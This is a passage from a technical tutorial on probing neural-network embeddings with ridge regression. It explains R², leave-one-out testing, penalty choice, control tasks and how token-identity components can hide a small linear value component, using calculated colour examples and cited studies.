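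The baseline is far above what fitting random vectors would give. The smallest set has 39,168 images and four concepts with 138 levels in total, so the chance level is 134/39,167, or about 0.3%. The baseline is probably higher because it comes from an untrained network, whose embeddings still depend on the pixels, and these change with an object's size, position and colour. Untrained token embeddings don't depend on any such input, so k/(n − 1) is a suitable baseline for them, but not for hidden states or image embeddings.

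Classification can be perfect without a high R². In other constructed examples, linear readouts identify every level of both concepts correctly while R² ranges from 0.32 to 0.83, because each embedding can vary within the region that gives the right answer. In the trained models, the unexplained variance was spread over many directions, and none was dominant. A separate remainder for each combination would produce this pattern, but so would noise, and whitening makes an even spread more likely in either case.

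## How ridge regression and R² measure a value

The value share comes from a regression that predicts the embeddings from a value, such as red intensity, while a ridge probe predicts the value from the embeddings. The probe's R² depends mainly on the size of the penalty and on which tokens the researcher holds out. Any number in this section without a named study is an illustration calculated from the stated assumptions, not a measurement.

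### From embeddings to weights

Take n tokens, each with an embedding of d coordinates and a known value. The first step is to subtract the mean embedding from every embedding and the mean value from every value. The probe's constant then drops out of the fit, so the penalty does not affect it, and one adds it back at the end. If x_i is the centred embedding of token i and y_i its centred value, ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

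Σ (y_i − w·x_i)² + λ|w|²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets its strength. Ordinary regression is the case λ = 0. With the centred embeddings as the rows of a matrix X and the centred values in a column y, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every positive λ, even if there are more coordinates than tokens and ordinary regression has no unique solution.

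The singular value decomposition of X shows what the penalty does. It finds perpendicular directions in the embedding space along which the tokens' positions are uncorrelated with one another. Let σ_j² be the sum of the squared positions along direction j, which is n times the variance in that direction, and let p_j be the list of those positions rescaled to length 1. The fitted values are then

ŷ = Σ_j [σ_j²/(σ_j² + λ)] (p_j·y) p_j

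Without a penalty, every factor in square brackets is 1. With a penalty, the fit keeps nearly all of the signal in directions where σ_j² is much larger than λ, half where the two are equal, and little where σ_j² is much smaller. The penalty therefore shrinks the fit most in the directions with the least variance, whether or not they carry the value.

In the invented example of sixteen reds in two dimensions, σ² is about 37.8 along the value component and 64 along the remainder. A penalty of 1 leaves 97% of the red signal, and a penalty of 37.8 leaves half. With the larger penalty, the probe predicts 0.75 for full red and 0.25 for no red. The predictions are still in order and evenly spaced, but each is only half as far from the average as it should be.

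The effect of λ depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we halve every embedding, each σ² falls to a quarter, and a penalty of 1 has the effect that a penalty of 4 had before. Many researchers therefore rescale each coordinate to a variance of 1. *Molecules Meet Language* (Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemical properties in a network trained on molecules, calculates the rescaling from the training data only, so that no information leaks from the test data. Even after rescaling, the variance can differ widely between the directions that the decomposition finds.

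### Scoring tokens the probe has not seen

R² compares the squared errors of the predictions with the variance of the values. With y_i now the original value and ȳ the mean,

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and predicting the mean for every token scores 0. Worse predictions give a negative score, with no lower limit.

On the tokens used for fitting, R² can be high for any labels. After centring, n tokens vary in at most n − 1 directions. If their embeddings have at least n − 1 coordinates and vary in all n − 1 directions, any list of values can be fitted exactly with some set of weights. Without a ridge penalty, 16 such tokens with 64 coordinates therefore reach an R² of 1, whether their labels are red intensities or random numbers. For 216 random embeddings with 64 coordinates, the average R² without a penalty is 64/215, or about 30%.

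With so few tokens, the natural remedy is leave-one-out testing, the method by which Fraser predicted each colour from the other 215. A single R² then covers all n predictions. This does not require n separate fits. The fit to all tokens gives predictions ŷ = Hy, where H, the hat matrix, depends on the embeddings and λ but not on the values. Its diagonal entry h_ii measures how strongly a token's own value pulls on its prediction. The leave-one-out error for token i is

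(y_i − ŷ_i)/(1 − h_ii)

To see why, suppose we replace y_i with the prediction from the fit without token i, which is y_i − ε, where ε is this error. Adding the token back with this value leaves that fit unchanged, because the token has no error there. So changing y_i by −ε changes the full fit's prediction from ŷ_i to y_i − ε. The full fit's prediction changes by h_ii for each unit of change in y_i, so y_i − ε = ŷ_i − h_ii ε, which rearranges to the formula.

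Now suppose that each token has an axis of its own, at right angles to all the others, and that all embeddings have the same length. The embeddings identify the tokens perfectly and contain nothing about red. With a small enough penalty, training R² comes as close to 1 as we like. The weights are a combination of the training tokens' axes, though, so a held-out token's own axis has no weight, and the probe predicts the mean of the other tokens. That mean is slightly worse than the overall mean, because leaving out a high value lowers it and leaving out a low value raises it. The error is n/(n − 1) times the token's distance from the overall mean, which gives

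R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))²

for every positive λ. This is −0.009 for 216 tokens and −0.14 for 16.

Fraser's embeddings have only 64 coordinates, too few for 216 perpendicular axes. If we draw 216 embeddings at random from a normal distribution in 64 dimensions, ordinary regression has an expected leave-one-out R² of about −0.44, because it fits noise, which adds error to its predictions. A very large penalty shrinks the weights towards zero and raises R² to −0.009. A clearly negative R² can therefore mean that the penalty was too small.

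### Choosing the penalty

Researchers usually try a grid of penalties and keep the one with the smallest error on data not used for fitting. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) predicts the locations of places and the death years of historical figures from language models and from simple word vectors. Barenholtz tries up to 29 penalties between 0.01 and 100,000 and compares them by efficient leave-one-out testing inside the training set. The test set isn't used to choose the penalty, because picking the one with the best test score would inflate that score. For the 216 colours, this means choosing λ again for each held-out colour using only the other 215, which takes little computation with the hat matrix.

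The same rule applies to other choices, such as which layer to probe. Barenholtz picks the layer on validation data from the training portion. Shkolnikov (2026) reads the joint angles of hands from image models, and first picked the layer with the best test score. He then checked the result with nested cross-validation, which makes every choice using only the training data in each of ten splits. The best model's R² was 0.559 with the first method and 0.563 with the second, so choosing the layer by test score did little harm in that case, with 6,400 training images.

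If the formula uses the average error instead of the sum, the penalty also has to be adjusted for the number of training examples. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the penalty with 64% of their data, refit with 80%, and multiply the penalty by 0.8, which is equivalent to keeping λ fixed in the formula with the sum.

Differences in embedding size can also distort comparisons, because a probe with more coordinates has more ways to fit. Barenholtz compares 300-dimensional word vectors with language-model vectors of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, then repeats the test after reducing the models' vectors to the 300 directions of greatest variance.

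### Several channels and a subspace of fixed dimension

A probe for red, green and blue consists of three regressions on the same embeddings, and its weights form a matrix W with one column per channel. The usual summary is the mean of the three R² values. The separate scores are worth reporting too, because two channels at 1 and one at 0 have the same mean as three channels at 0.67. In Shkolnikov's test on photographs of heads, R² was 0.948 for pitch (nodding) and 0.168 for roll (tilting sideways), and the best model's mean over the three angles was 0.607.

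The columns of W span a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are targets. Reduced-rank ridge regression limits the subspace to a chosen number of dimensions, r. Shkolnikov fits an ordinary ridge probe, takes the singular value decomposition of W, and keeps the r largest components, so all predictions depend on only r weighted sums of the coordinates. The classical method for λ = 0 truncates the fitted values instead, which gives the smallest training error for that rank. Truncating W ignores how much the embeddings vary along each direction.

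The limit has an effect only if r is smaller than the number of targets. Shkolnikov tries ranks of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for five finger angles, so ranks 5, 6 and 8 must give identical probes. A rank of 3 likewise changes nothing with three colour channels.

Testing whether three dimensions are enough requires more targets, such as a yes-or-no target for each of the 18 channel levels. Ranks above 3 do not improve the fit if the embeddings form a plain cube, but the fit keeps improving up to rank 15 if every level has its own direction. Either way, the method returns a subspace of probe weights, which may differ from the value subspace.

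### Single colours, whole planes and ranges

When a researcher leaves out a single colour, the other 215 still include 35 that share its level of red, 35 that share its green and 35 that share its blue, so the probe only has to combine levels that were in its training data. Leaving out a whole plane of the cube, such as all 36 colours with full red, removes that level from training. The probe must then extrapolate if the missing level is full red or no red, and interpolate across a gap if it is one of the four levels in between.

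The table gives the calculated R² for red with a very small penalty and no noise. The separate directions are perpendicular and equal in length. For the planes, each of the six red levels is left out in turn, and one R² is calculated from all the predictions together.

| Left out at a time | Plain cube | One direction per level | One direction per colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training R²) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
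| One colour | 1 | 1 | −0.009 |
| One plane of 36 colours | 1 | −0.44 | −0.44 |

In the middle code, the six reds have no order. The probe learns a separate weight for each level, which is enough to predict any single left-out colour perfectly. When a whole level is left out, the probe can only predict the mean of the other five, and R² is 1 − (6/5)², or −0.44. Fraser left out single colours, so the recovered cube rules out a separate direction for every colour but not a separate direction for every level. The averaging argument favours an ordered scale, and leaving out whole levels would test this directly.

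Barenholtz uses both kinds of test. A random split gave R² values of 0.48 to 0.89 for coordinates. When the probe had to predict places on a continent missing from its training data, every set of vectors scored below zero. For death years split into five blocks with equal numbers of people, R² ranged from −0.27 to 0.19.

The probe may still have learned something despite these negative scores, because the baseline is also negative. If values are evenly spread and we leave out each fifth of the range in turn, a baseline that always predicts the training mean has an R² of −0.54. The baseline for real death years depends on how they are distributed, so that baseline should appear next to the probe's score.

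Sometimes whole groups are left out because each contains near-duplicates. Shkolnikov's 15,678 images of heads show only 20 people, so a random split would put similar images of the same person in both the training and test sets. The probe was therefore trained on images of 16 people and tested on images of the other four.

### R² and squared correlation

Some studies report the squared correlation between predictions and true values, and the two measures are easy to confuse because they coincide for ordinary regression on its own training data. On held-out data they can differ widely. If r is the correlation, s_ŷ and s_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the values, and b is the average error, then

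R² = r² − (r − s_ŷ/s_y)² − (b/s_y)²

The second term is the amount a wrong scale lowers R², and the third is the amount a wrong offset lowers it. Squared correlation includes neither term, so it is never lower than R². With a penalty that halves the signal, the sixteen reds have a squared correlation of 1 and an R² of 0.75. If the probe has the right scale but every prediction is 0.1 too high, the squared correlation is again 1 and R² is 0.89.

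Squared correlation also ignores the sign. In the null case with one axis per token, the leave-one-out prediction decreases slightly and exactly linearly as the true value rises. The correlation is therefore −1 and its square is 1, even though the embeddings contain no information about the value.

Predictions can also contain a useful signal when R² is low. Shkolnikov ran a dedicated hand-tracking program on the same images without fitting it to them, and it had an R² of −2.44, so its mean squared error was 3.44 times the variance of the angles. A consistent error in scale or offset could account for part of this. A correlation would show whether the program at least put the angles in the right order.

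### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and control tasks

Shuffling the values among the tokens and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of λ, shows which scores can arise by chance. This check is most useful when there are few tokens. Elabid and colleagues shuffled the training labels, and test R² fell to about zero. But with 635,522 training molecules and 256 coordinates, an ordinary regression on random labels has an expected test R² of about −0.0004, so a score near zero was almost certain.

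Shuffled labels can also measure how much a particular probe can memorise, in which case the control probe should use the same penalty as the real one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this. If the penalty were tuned separately on the shuffled labels, it would tend to be large, and the control would score near chance however flexible the real probe was. With R², it is better to report the control's score than to subtract it, because subtracting a control score of −0.44 would turn a real score of 0.5 into 0.94.

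Probing an untrained network tests whether the information comes from training. Random token embeddings contain nothing about red, so for embeddings this control adds little beyond shuffling. The control matters more for hidden states because an untrained network can pass on information from its inputs, as in the experiment with the easy and hard questions. Barenholtz instead compares language models with word vectors that need no network to process the name, to find out how much the models' layers add.

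Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds structure in the vectors or learns the task itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. For parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but much higher on the control (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points.

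Memorising helps only if the same word appears in both training and test data. Each token has a single embedding, so a held-out token is always new, and the control task reduces to shuffled labels. A more informative version for the colour grid shuffles the six red intensities among the six levels and gives all 36 colours of a level the same new value. With one direction per level, a probe that leaves out single colours scores 1 on this control, as it does on the real values. With a plain cube, it scores about 0.2 on average. The control thus separates two codes that leave-one-out R² on the real values does not distinguish. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* similarly gives all hidden states at one position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, to measure how well a probe can do just by recognising the position.

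According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But it does not show that training produced the encoding, because a probe of an untrained network can also be selective.

Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task only memorises, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels, after a probe that had looked the most selective in other tests scored 74% on a control task. This concern applies directly to embeddings with a large identity remainder. If each token has its own direction, even random labels are a linear function of the embeddings, so a high control score on tokens seen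 in training may reflect the embeddings as much as the probe.

### When the weights themselves are the goal

Elabid and colleagues' network turns a written description of a molecule into a vector and can turn vectors back into molecules. They move a molecule's vector along the probe's weight vector w and check whether the property, such as the estimated solubility in fat, rises in the decoded molecules. They prefer ordinary regression for this because a ridge penalty may rotate w as well as shorten it. In the decomposition, the penalty multiplies each component of w by its own factor, σ_j²/(σ_j² + λ), so the direction generally changes unless these factors are equal.

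Their comparison of ridge and ordinary regression is harder to explain. Ridge regression raised the mean R² over 14 properties from 0.707 to 0.741. For the part of each property that simple statistics of the written description could not predict, it raised the mean from 0.564 to 0.625. They attribute the gains to regularisation. But with 635,522 training molecules, overfitting lowers the R² of ordinary regression by at most about 0.0004, and a penalty cannot recover more than that. Some other difference between the two sets of fits seems more likely to explain the gains. With coordinates rescaled to a variance of 1, even a penalty of 1,000 would remove only 0.16% of the signal in a direction of average variance, so it would barely rotate w. The choice of method matters much more with a few hundred tokens.

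It is also unclear whether ordinary regression gives the better direction for changing a vector. As λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to Xᵀy, which for a single value is the direction of the shift A. The penalty therefore turns w from the best readout direction towards the direction in which the embeddings move. In the example with the doubled first coordinate, the penalty narrows the angle between w and A from 36 degrees to 22 degrees at λ = 100 and about 5 degrees at λ = 1,000. To change an embedding the way an increase in red would, one can estimate A directly by regressing the embeddings on the value.

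Gao and colleagues give another reason to keep the penalty. They fitted probes for yes-or-no concepts in language models, using logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and repeatedly dropped 20% of the examples to see how much the direction of the weights changed. The median cosine between the directions was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. The difference between the two class means, which is the counterpart of A for yes-or-no labels, was even more stable on average, but it predicted the labels about 7 percentage points less accurately than the tuned probe.

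## How token identity can hide a small value component

A ridge probe can score badly on a perfectly straight value component if the identity remainder is much larger. The score also depends on the number of tokens and dimensions, so this section works through two cases by hand, 16 reds and 216 colours, both in 64 dimensions. Numbers without a named source are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured.

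### Sixteen reds in 64 dimensions

Take sixteen evenly spaced reds and let z_i be the red intensity of token i in standard units, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the centred embeddings are

x_i = s z_i u + r q_i

Here u is a unit vector along the value line, and q_i is a unit vector unique to token i. The q_i are orthogonal to u and to each other, so together with u they span 17 of the 64 dimensions. The value component has variance s², each remainder has squared length r², and the value share is about s²/(s² + r²).

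The weights u/s give z_i exactly for every token, whatever the size of r. But a ridge probe fitted to some of the tokens doesn't find these weights, because there is a second way to fit its training data.

Let the probe's weight along u be κ/s, so that the value component contributes κz_j to the prediction for training token j. If κ is less than 1, a gap of (1 − κ)z_j remains. The probe can close some of it with a weight b_j along q_j, which affects no other token. The cost of doing so is

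((1 − κ)z_j − r b_j)² + λb_j²

and the best choice of b_j reduces this to λ(1 − κ)²z_j²/(r² + λ). Let S be the sum of z_j² over the training tokens, which is about 15. Adding up the costs, and including the penalty on the weight along u, gives a total of

λ [ (1 − κ)²S/(r² + λ) + κ²/s² ]

This is smallest when

κ = s²S/(s²S + r² + λ)

A held-out token has its own identity direction, where the probe has no weight. The probe therefore predicts κz, the true value z shrunk towards the mean by a factor of κ, and R² is 1 − (1 − κ)².

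The cause of the shrinkage is easiest to see when λ is close to zero. Many weight vectors then fit the training tokens exactly, and ridge regression gives approximately the shortest. Reading the value from its small component alone requires a long weight vector, of length 1/s. A shorter vector can fit the same tokens by memorising part of each token's value along that token's own large remainder, so the ridge solution relies heavily on memorisation.

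The table gives the results with λ near zero. The last column is the exact R² for leaving out one token at a time.

| Value share | κ | R² from the formula | Leave-one-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2% | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The last two columns differ because the formula ignores two effects of leaving out a token. The probe's constant is the mean of the 15 training values, so it shifts away from the value left out. S also depends on which token is left out; after centring, it is 16.0 without one of the middle reds and 13.2 without one of the extremes.

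In all three rows, the red line is exactly straight and the embeddings contain the exact red value. At a 2% share, the formula's predictions run from 0.38 for no red to 0.62 for full red, evenly spaced and in the right order. With a fixed set of training tokens, the predictions stay in order however small the share is. When one token is left out at a time, the order holds at 10% and 2% but not at 0.5%, where the constant shifts by as much as the remaining signal.

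### The remainder acts as a ridge penalty

The penalty λ and the squared length r² appear in the formula for κ only as a sum. Remainders of squared length r² therefore shrink the predictions as much as an extra ridge penalty of r² would, and this shrinkage remains even when λ is zero.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, proved a general version. They add q random coordinates to the data, each with variance λ/q, and fit the shortest weight vector that reproduces the training values exactly. As q grows, the predictions converge to those of a ridge regression with penalty λ on the original coordinates. This happens because ridge regression depends on the training examples only through their dot products. Many small random coordinates add λ to each example's dot product with itself and almost nothing to the dot products between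 different examples, which is the same change a ridge penalty makes. In their simulation with 64 examples and 50 original coordinates, adding about 200 random ones brought the predictions very close to the limit.

They also found the effect in real data, when predicting ten clinical measurements from liver gene activity in 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the best penalty was clearly positive. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements and was close to the best for four others. They interpret this to mean that a few high-variance directions predict the measurements, while the many low-variance directions provide the regularisation.

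If the remainder already shrinks the predictions too much, the best explicit penalty may be negative. In the formula for κ, a λ just above −r² nearly cancels the remainder's effect and brings κ almost to 1. Kobak and colleagues found a best penalty of −150 in a simulation with 64 examples and 1,000 correlated coordinates. According to *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025), Wu and Xu (2020) showed that negative penalties help when the signal is strong relative to the noise and lies mostly along high-variance directions. A small value component doesn't meet the second condition unless the remainder is spread very thinly. The fit also becomes unstable when −λ approaches one of the σ_j² values from the singular value decomposition. Still, if a search always selects the smallest penalty on its grid, the embeddings may already be acting as a penalty.

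### Overlapping remainders add noise

The remainders of real tokens are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to each other. If they point in random directions at right angles to the value line, the cosine between two of them has a typical size of 1/√64, or 0.125. A held-out token then has a small component along every training token's remainder, so the probe's prediction for it includes a little of what the probe memorised along those directions.

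We can estimate the size of this noise by keeping the weights from the perpendicular case. With λ near zero, training token j contributes (1 − κ)z_j times its overlap with the held-out token. Over all training tokens, these contributions sum to noise with a standard deviation of (1 − κ)√(S/64). At a 2% share this is 0.37, compared with 0.23 for the shrunken signal, and the noise lowers R² from 0.41 to 0.28. If we also refit the probe to account for the overlaps, leaving out one token at a time, R² averages roughly 0.2 at a 2% share and −0.2 at 0.5%.

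More dimensions reduce the noise, because the average squared overlap is one over the number of dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that the same geometry makes a language model's loss fall in inverse proportion to its width when many features share the space.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, treat shrinkage and noise together. They call the fraction of the signal that remains the survival, and the standard deviation of the noise from irrelevant directions the contamination. For a noiseless linear signal with variance 1, the squared test error is

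(1 − survival)² + contamination²

Here κ is the survival and the overlap noise is the contamination. To tell whether a value is above or below average, however, the probe only needs the right sign. For normally distributed data, the rate of sign errors is

1/2 − (1/π) arctan(survival/contamination)

Shrinking every prediction by the same factor changes the first error but not the second. When survival is 0.23 and contamination is 0.37, the sign is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Perpendicular remainders cause no contamination, so the sign is always right even when R² is 0.14.

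Muthukumar and colleagues proved that R² can be near zero even when predictions are almost always on the correct side of the average. In their model, a few directions have more variance than the rest, the signal lies in one of them, and the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. For an intermediate range of variances, the squared error approaches that of always predicting the mean, so R² goes to 0, but the rate of sign errors also goes to 0. This happens because survival and contamination both shrink to 0, and contamination shrinks faster. The proof assumes normally distributed coordinates and describes the limit of very large datasets, so it doesn't establish what happens with sixteen tokens.

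### 216 colours in 64 dimensions

The remainders of 216 colours cannot all be perpendicular to one another in 64 dimensions, and the probe has too few coordinates to memorise each training token separately. Its R² then depends on how much of the remainder lies along the value directions.

Suppose the remainder is independent of the colour and has the same variance, τ², in each of the 64 dimensions, including those of the value subspace. For a single value, the coordinate along the value line is then sz plus noise of variance τ². The other 63 coordinates contain no information about z or about this noise, so the best linear readout ignores them. It multiplies the useful coordinate by s/(s² + τ²), and its R² on new tokens is

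R² = s²/(s² + τ²)

No linear readout can do better, however many tokens it is trained on. The value share is instead s²/(s² + 64τ²), because it counts the remainder in all 64 dimensions. A value can therefore have a small share and still be large relative to the remainder along its own line. At a 10% share, 64τ² is 9s², so τ² is 0.14s² and the attainable R² is 0.88.

If the red, green and blue channels split the 10% equally, each has a third of that variance but the same noise along its direction, so the attainable R² for each drops to 0.70.

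A probe also has to estimate its weights from a limited number of tokens. For ordinary regression with 215 training tokens and 64 coordinates, errors in the weights multiply the expected squared error by about 1.44, which lowers the three-channel score from 0.70 to about 0.57. A well-chosen ridge penalty can recover some of this loss.

| Total value share | One value, best possible | One value, ordinary regression | Three channels, best possible | Three channels, ordinary regression |
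|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 2% | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.5% | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

In the 2% row, ordinary regression has an R² of zero for all three channels even though the cube is present, so a low R² does not prove that a value subspace is absent.

A high R² doesn't show that the value share is large, either. If the remainder varies only in the 61 directions outside the three value directions, an exact linear readout exists, and 215 training tokens are enough to determine its 64 weights and constant uniquely. With a very small penalty, the leave-one-out R² is then 1 at any value share, even 0.1%. So a cube with a 0.1% share can score 1 while a cube with a 10% share scores 0.57.

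(An exact readout also existed for the sixteen reds, but fifteen training tokens could not single it out from all the other weights that fitted them.)

There is some reason to expect the second situation in Fraser's colour-mixing network. In the first, an R² of 0.70 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is more than the 0.2 step between neighbouring levels. Averaging two colours would reduce the noise to 0.16, still more than the half-step that separates a right answer from a wrong one. A network that mixes colours by averaging along these directions could not answer almost perfectly with that much noise, so training should push the remainder out of those directions. But the network may mix colours in some other way, and a recognisable cube in a plot of probe predictions doesn't show how much of the embeddings' variance the cube takes up.

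### Why plots and nearest neighbours can miss the value

Researchers often inspect embeddings before fitting a probe, for example by plotting the principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by variance) or listing the tokens nearest to a given token. Neither method uses the value, so they show whatever contributes most to the variance and distances between embeddings.

Suppose the three colour channels together account for 10% of the variance, or 3.3% each, and the other 90% is spread evenly over 20 directions unrelated to colour, or 4.5% each. The first 20 principal components then contain nothing about colour. A plot of the first two or three would show no cube, although a probe can recover it exactly. The first principal component was also the remainder in the two-dimensional example with sixteen reds.

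Chance can have the same effect even if the remainder has no preferred direction. For 16 random remainders in 64 dimensions, the direction of greatest variance has roughly twice the average variance among the 15 directions the tokens span. A value component with a 2% share adds only about a third of that average to one direction, so the first principal component will mostly reflect chance. If the remainders are exactly perpendicular and equal in length, no direction has greater variance by chance, and the first principal component orders all 16 reds perfectly.

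Cosine similarities have a different weakness, because each one compares only two tokens. When the value component has a 2% share and the remainders are perpendicular, the cosine between the centred embeddings of the two strongest reds is 0.04, and between full red and no red it is −0.05. Random overlaps between the remainders have a typical size of 0.125, larger than the difference between those two cosines.

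Distances between tokens don't reveal the value component reliably either. In units where s² is 1, two remainders contribute about 98 to the squared distance between their tokens, plus or minus 12 from random overlaps. Going from no red to full red adds only 10.6, and one step between neighbouring levels adds 0.05, so the nearest neighbour of full red could be almost any of the other fifteen tokens. A probe can do better because it adds up a weak trend across all the training tokens.

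Language models mix different kinds of information in a similar way. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau give the example of "boat", which a model may need to represent both as a vehicle and as a word that starts with "b" and rhymes with "goat". They separate the two kinds of information using model components that specialise in copying either meaning or token information. Before this separation, the representations of two words can be close because the words are similar in meaning, spelling or both.

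### Predicting brain activity from a few directions

A neuroscience study shows how far the useful directions can differ from those with the most variance. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) predicted people's brain activity from language models' vectors for the words they heard. They used three datasets: recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast, similar recordings from three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and brain scans of eight people listening to stories. They took the vectors from five depths of each of five trained language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, and used an untrained GPT-2 as a control.

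For each model and depth, they fitted a ridge regression from the vectors to the brain responses. They then kept the k directions of the vector space that accounted for most of the fitted responses, projected the vectors onto these directions, and fitted a new ridge regression. This is a form of reduced-rank regression, and there were enough brain responses for the limit on rank to matter. For comparison, they also projected the vectors onto the first k principal components and refitted the regression.

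For both weakly and strongly predictable recording sites, they found the smallest k at which the correlation between predicted and actual responses reached 99% of its maximum. Reduced-rank regression needed tens of directions (20 on average for the podcast), while principal components generally needed hundreds. Overall, 1–3% of the original dimensions were enough to match the full prediction, and a small set of directions often predicted better than the complete vectors. The 216-colour calculation suggests how this can happen, because most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.70 comes from fitting weights to dimensions that contain no information about the value.

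When Paris and Finn chose the directions without one participant's data and then fitted only the final regression to that participant, tens of directions were again nearly sufficient. Transfer between datasets was weaker but still better than with principal components. Overfitting to one person's recordings is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The comparison shows only that ranking directions by variance puts many less useful ones ahead of some useful ones, not that the useful directions have very little variance. Paris and Finn also point out that the small number may reflect coarse brain recordings rather than the language models. Prediction alone also doesn't identify what a direction represents. The loudness of the speech was easier to decode from the brain-predictive directions than from the same number of principal components, although the language models had received only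 a written transcript. Loudness probably correlates with some property of the text.

Their control shows how much token identity can contribute. At the embedding stage, the untrained GPT-2 predicted 350 of the podcast electrodes better than chance, compared with 275 for the trained one. At the last layer, the untrained model predicted 90 and the trained one 541. An untrained embedding encodes only which token a word is. But words recur in a podcast, so a regression can reuse the responses it has memorised, which a probe tested on held-out colour tokens cannot do.

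### Telling a hidden value from an absent one

When R² is low, the value may be present but shrunken, present but noisy, or absent. The correlation between the predictions and the true values, together with the calibration slope, helps to separate these cases. The calibration slope is the slope of the best line for estimating the true values from the predictions, and a slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the mean. The table gives calculated results for the sixteen reds with λ near zero, without the leave-one-out corrections.

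| Embeddings | R² | Correlation | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% value share, perpendicular remainders | 0.41 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 2% value share, random remainders | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| No value, random remainders | −0.23 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, multiplying every prediction's distance from the mean by 4.3 raises R² to 1. *Shrinkage to Infinity* studies this kind of correction, which scales up the shortest exact fit to reduce its test error. With random remainders, the correction also scales up the noise. The best factor in the second row is 1.2, which raises R² only from 0.276 to 0.285. As with the penalty, the researcher should choose the factor using only the training data.

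A correlation of 0.53 across sixteen tokens is weak evidence, because unrelated values would produce one at least that far from zero about once in thirty tries. Leave-one-out correlations also tend to be negative by chance, so they should be compared with the scores from shuffled labels rather than with zero. For the 216 colours at a 2% share, ordinary regression's R² of about 0 per channel is strong evidence that the colours are there, because the chance score is −0.44, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 under shuffling. If neighbouring items resemble each other, as successive moments of a brain recording do, shuffling them freely can underestimate chance scores. Paris and Finn instead shifted the responses in time relative to the words, which preserves the resemblance.

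The value share is sometimes the more sensitive test. In the same example, regressing the embeddings on the colours gives a measured share of 3.4%, about 14 standard deviations above the chance level of 1.4%. The measured share exceeds the true 2% because the fit also picks up some of the remainder. For the sixteen reds, a true share of 2% gives a measured share of about 8.7%. With random remainders, this is less than two standard deviations above chance, and neither test shows conclusively whether the embeddings have a value component.

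More training tokens help in such a case because S grows with their number. With perpendicular remainders and a 2% share, the R² from the formula rises from 0.41 with 15 tokens to 0.62 with 30 and 0.80 with 60. If the embeddings contain nothing about the value, the score stays at or below zero. *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022) reports a similar pattern for fits with almost no penalty. As the sample grew, the error from shrinkage fell towards zero in both of its simulated settings, but the error from noise fell in one and rose to a plateau in the other.

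If the vocabulary has no more tokens, one can fit the probe to random subsets of different sizes and see whether R² is still rising when all the tokens are used. The penalty needs tuning at each size, because fits with almost no penalty become very unstable when the number of training tokens is close to the number of dimensions. In simulations with 64 examples, Kobak and colleagues found that the error of such fits was very large near 64 coordinates and fell again beyond that.

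One can also train a small network several times with different random seeds. The value subspace will point in a different direction each time, so one fits a separate probe to each network and averages the predictions for each token. If the remainders come mostly from random initialization, their overlaps differ from run to run and the noise largely averages out. With ten runs, the correlation in the second row of the table would rise from 0.53 to 0.89, and R² from 0.28 to 0.40. The calibration slope would rise to 3.4, because the shrinkage is the same in every run and is now the main source of error. If the correlation barely improves, the errors are probably common to all the runs, which would happen if the task gives some tokens similar remainders.

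## How other concepts interfere with the probe

Embeddings also contain meaningful features that many tokens share. For example, the embedding of a colour name might reflect how common the name is as well as how red the colour is. A probe can learn about a shared feature because it varies across the training tokens, whereas it cannot learn one token's identity from other tokens. The probe may then cancel the feature's effect or use the feature to help predict the value. As before, numbers without a named source are calculated, not measured.

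### The best linear readout

Suppose a probe has no penalty and so many training tokens that overfitting is negligible. Let x be the centred embedding and y the centred value. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair, and let Cov(x, y) be the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the value. For weights w, the mean squared error is

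Var(y) − 2w·Cov(x, y) + wᵀΣw

At the minimum, the gradient with respect to w is zero, so Σw = Cov(x, y), which gives

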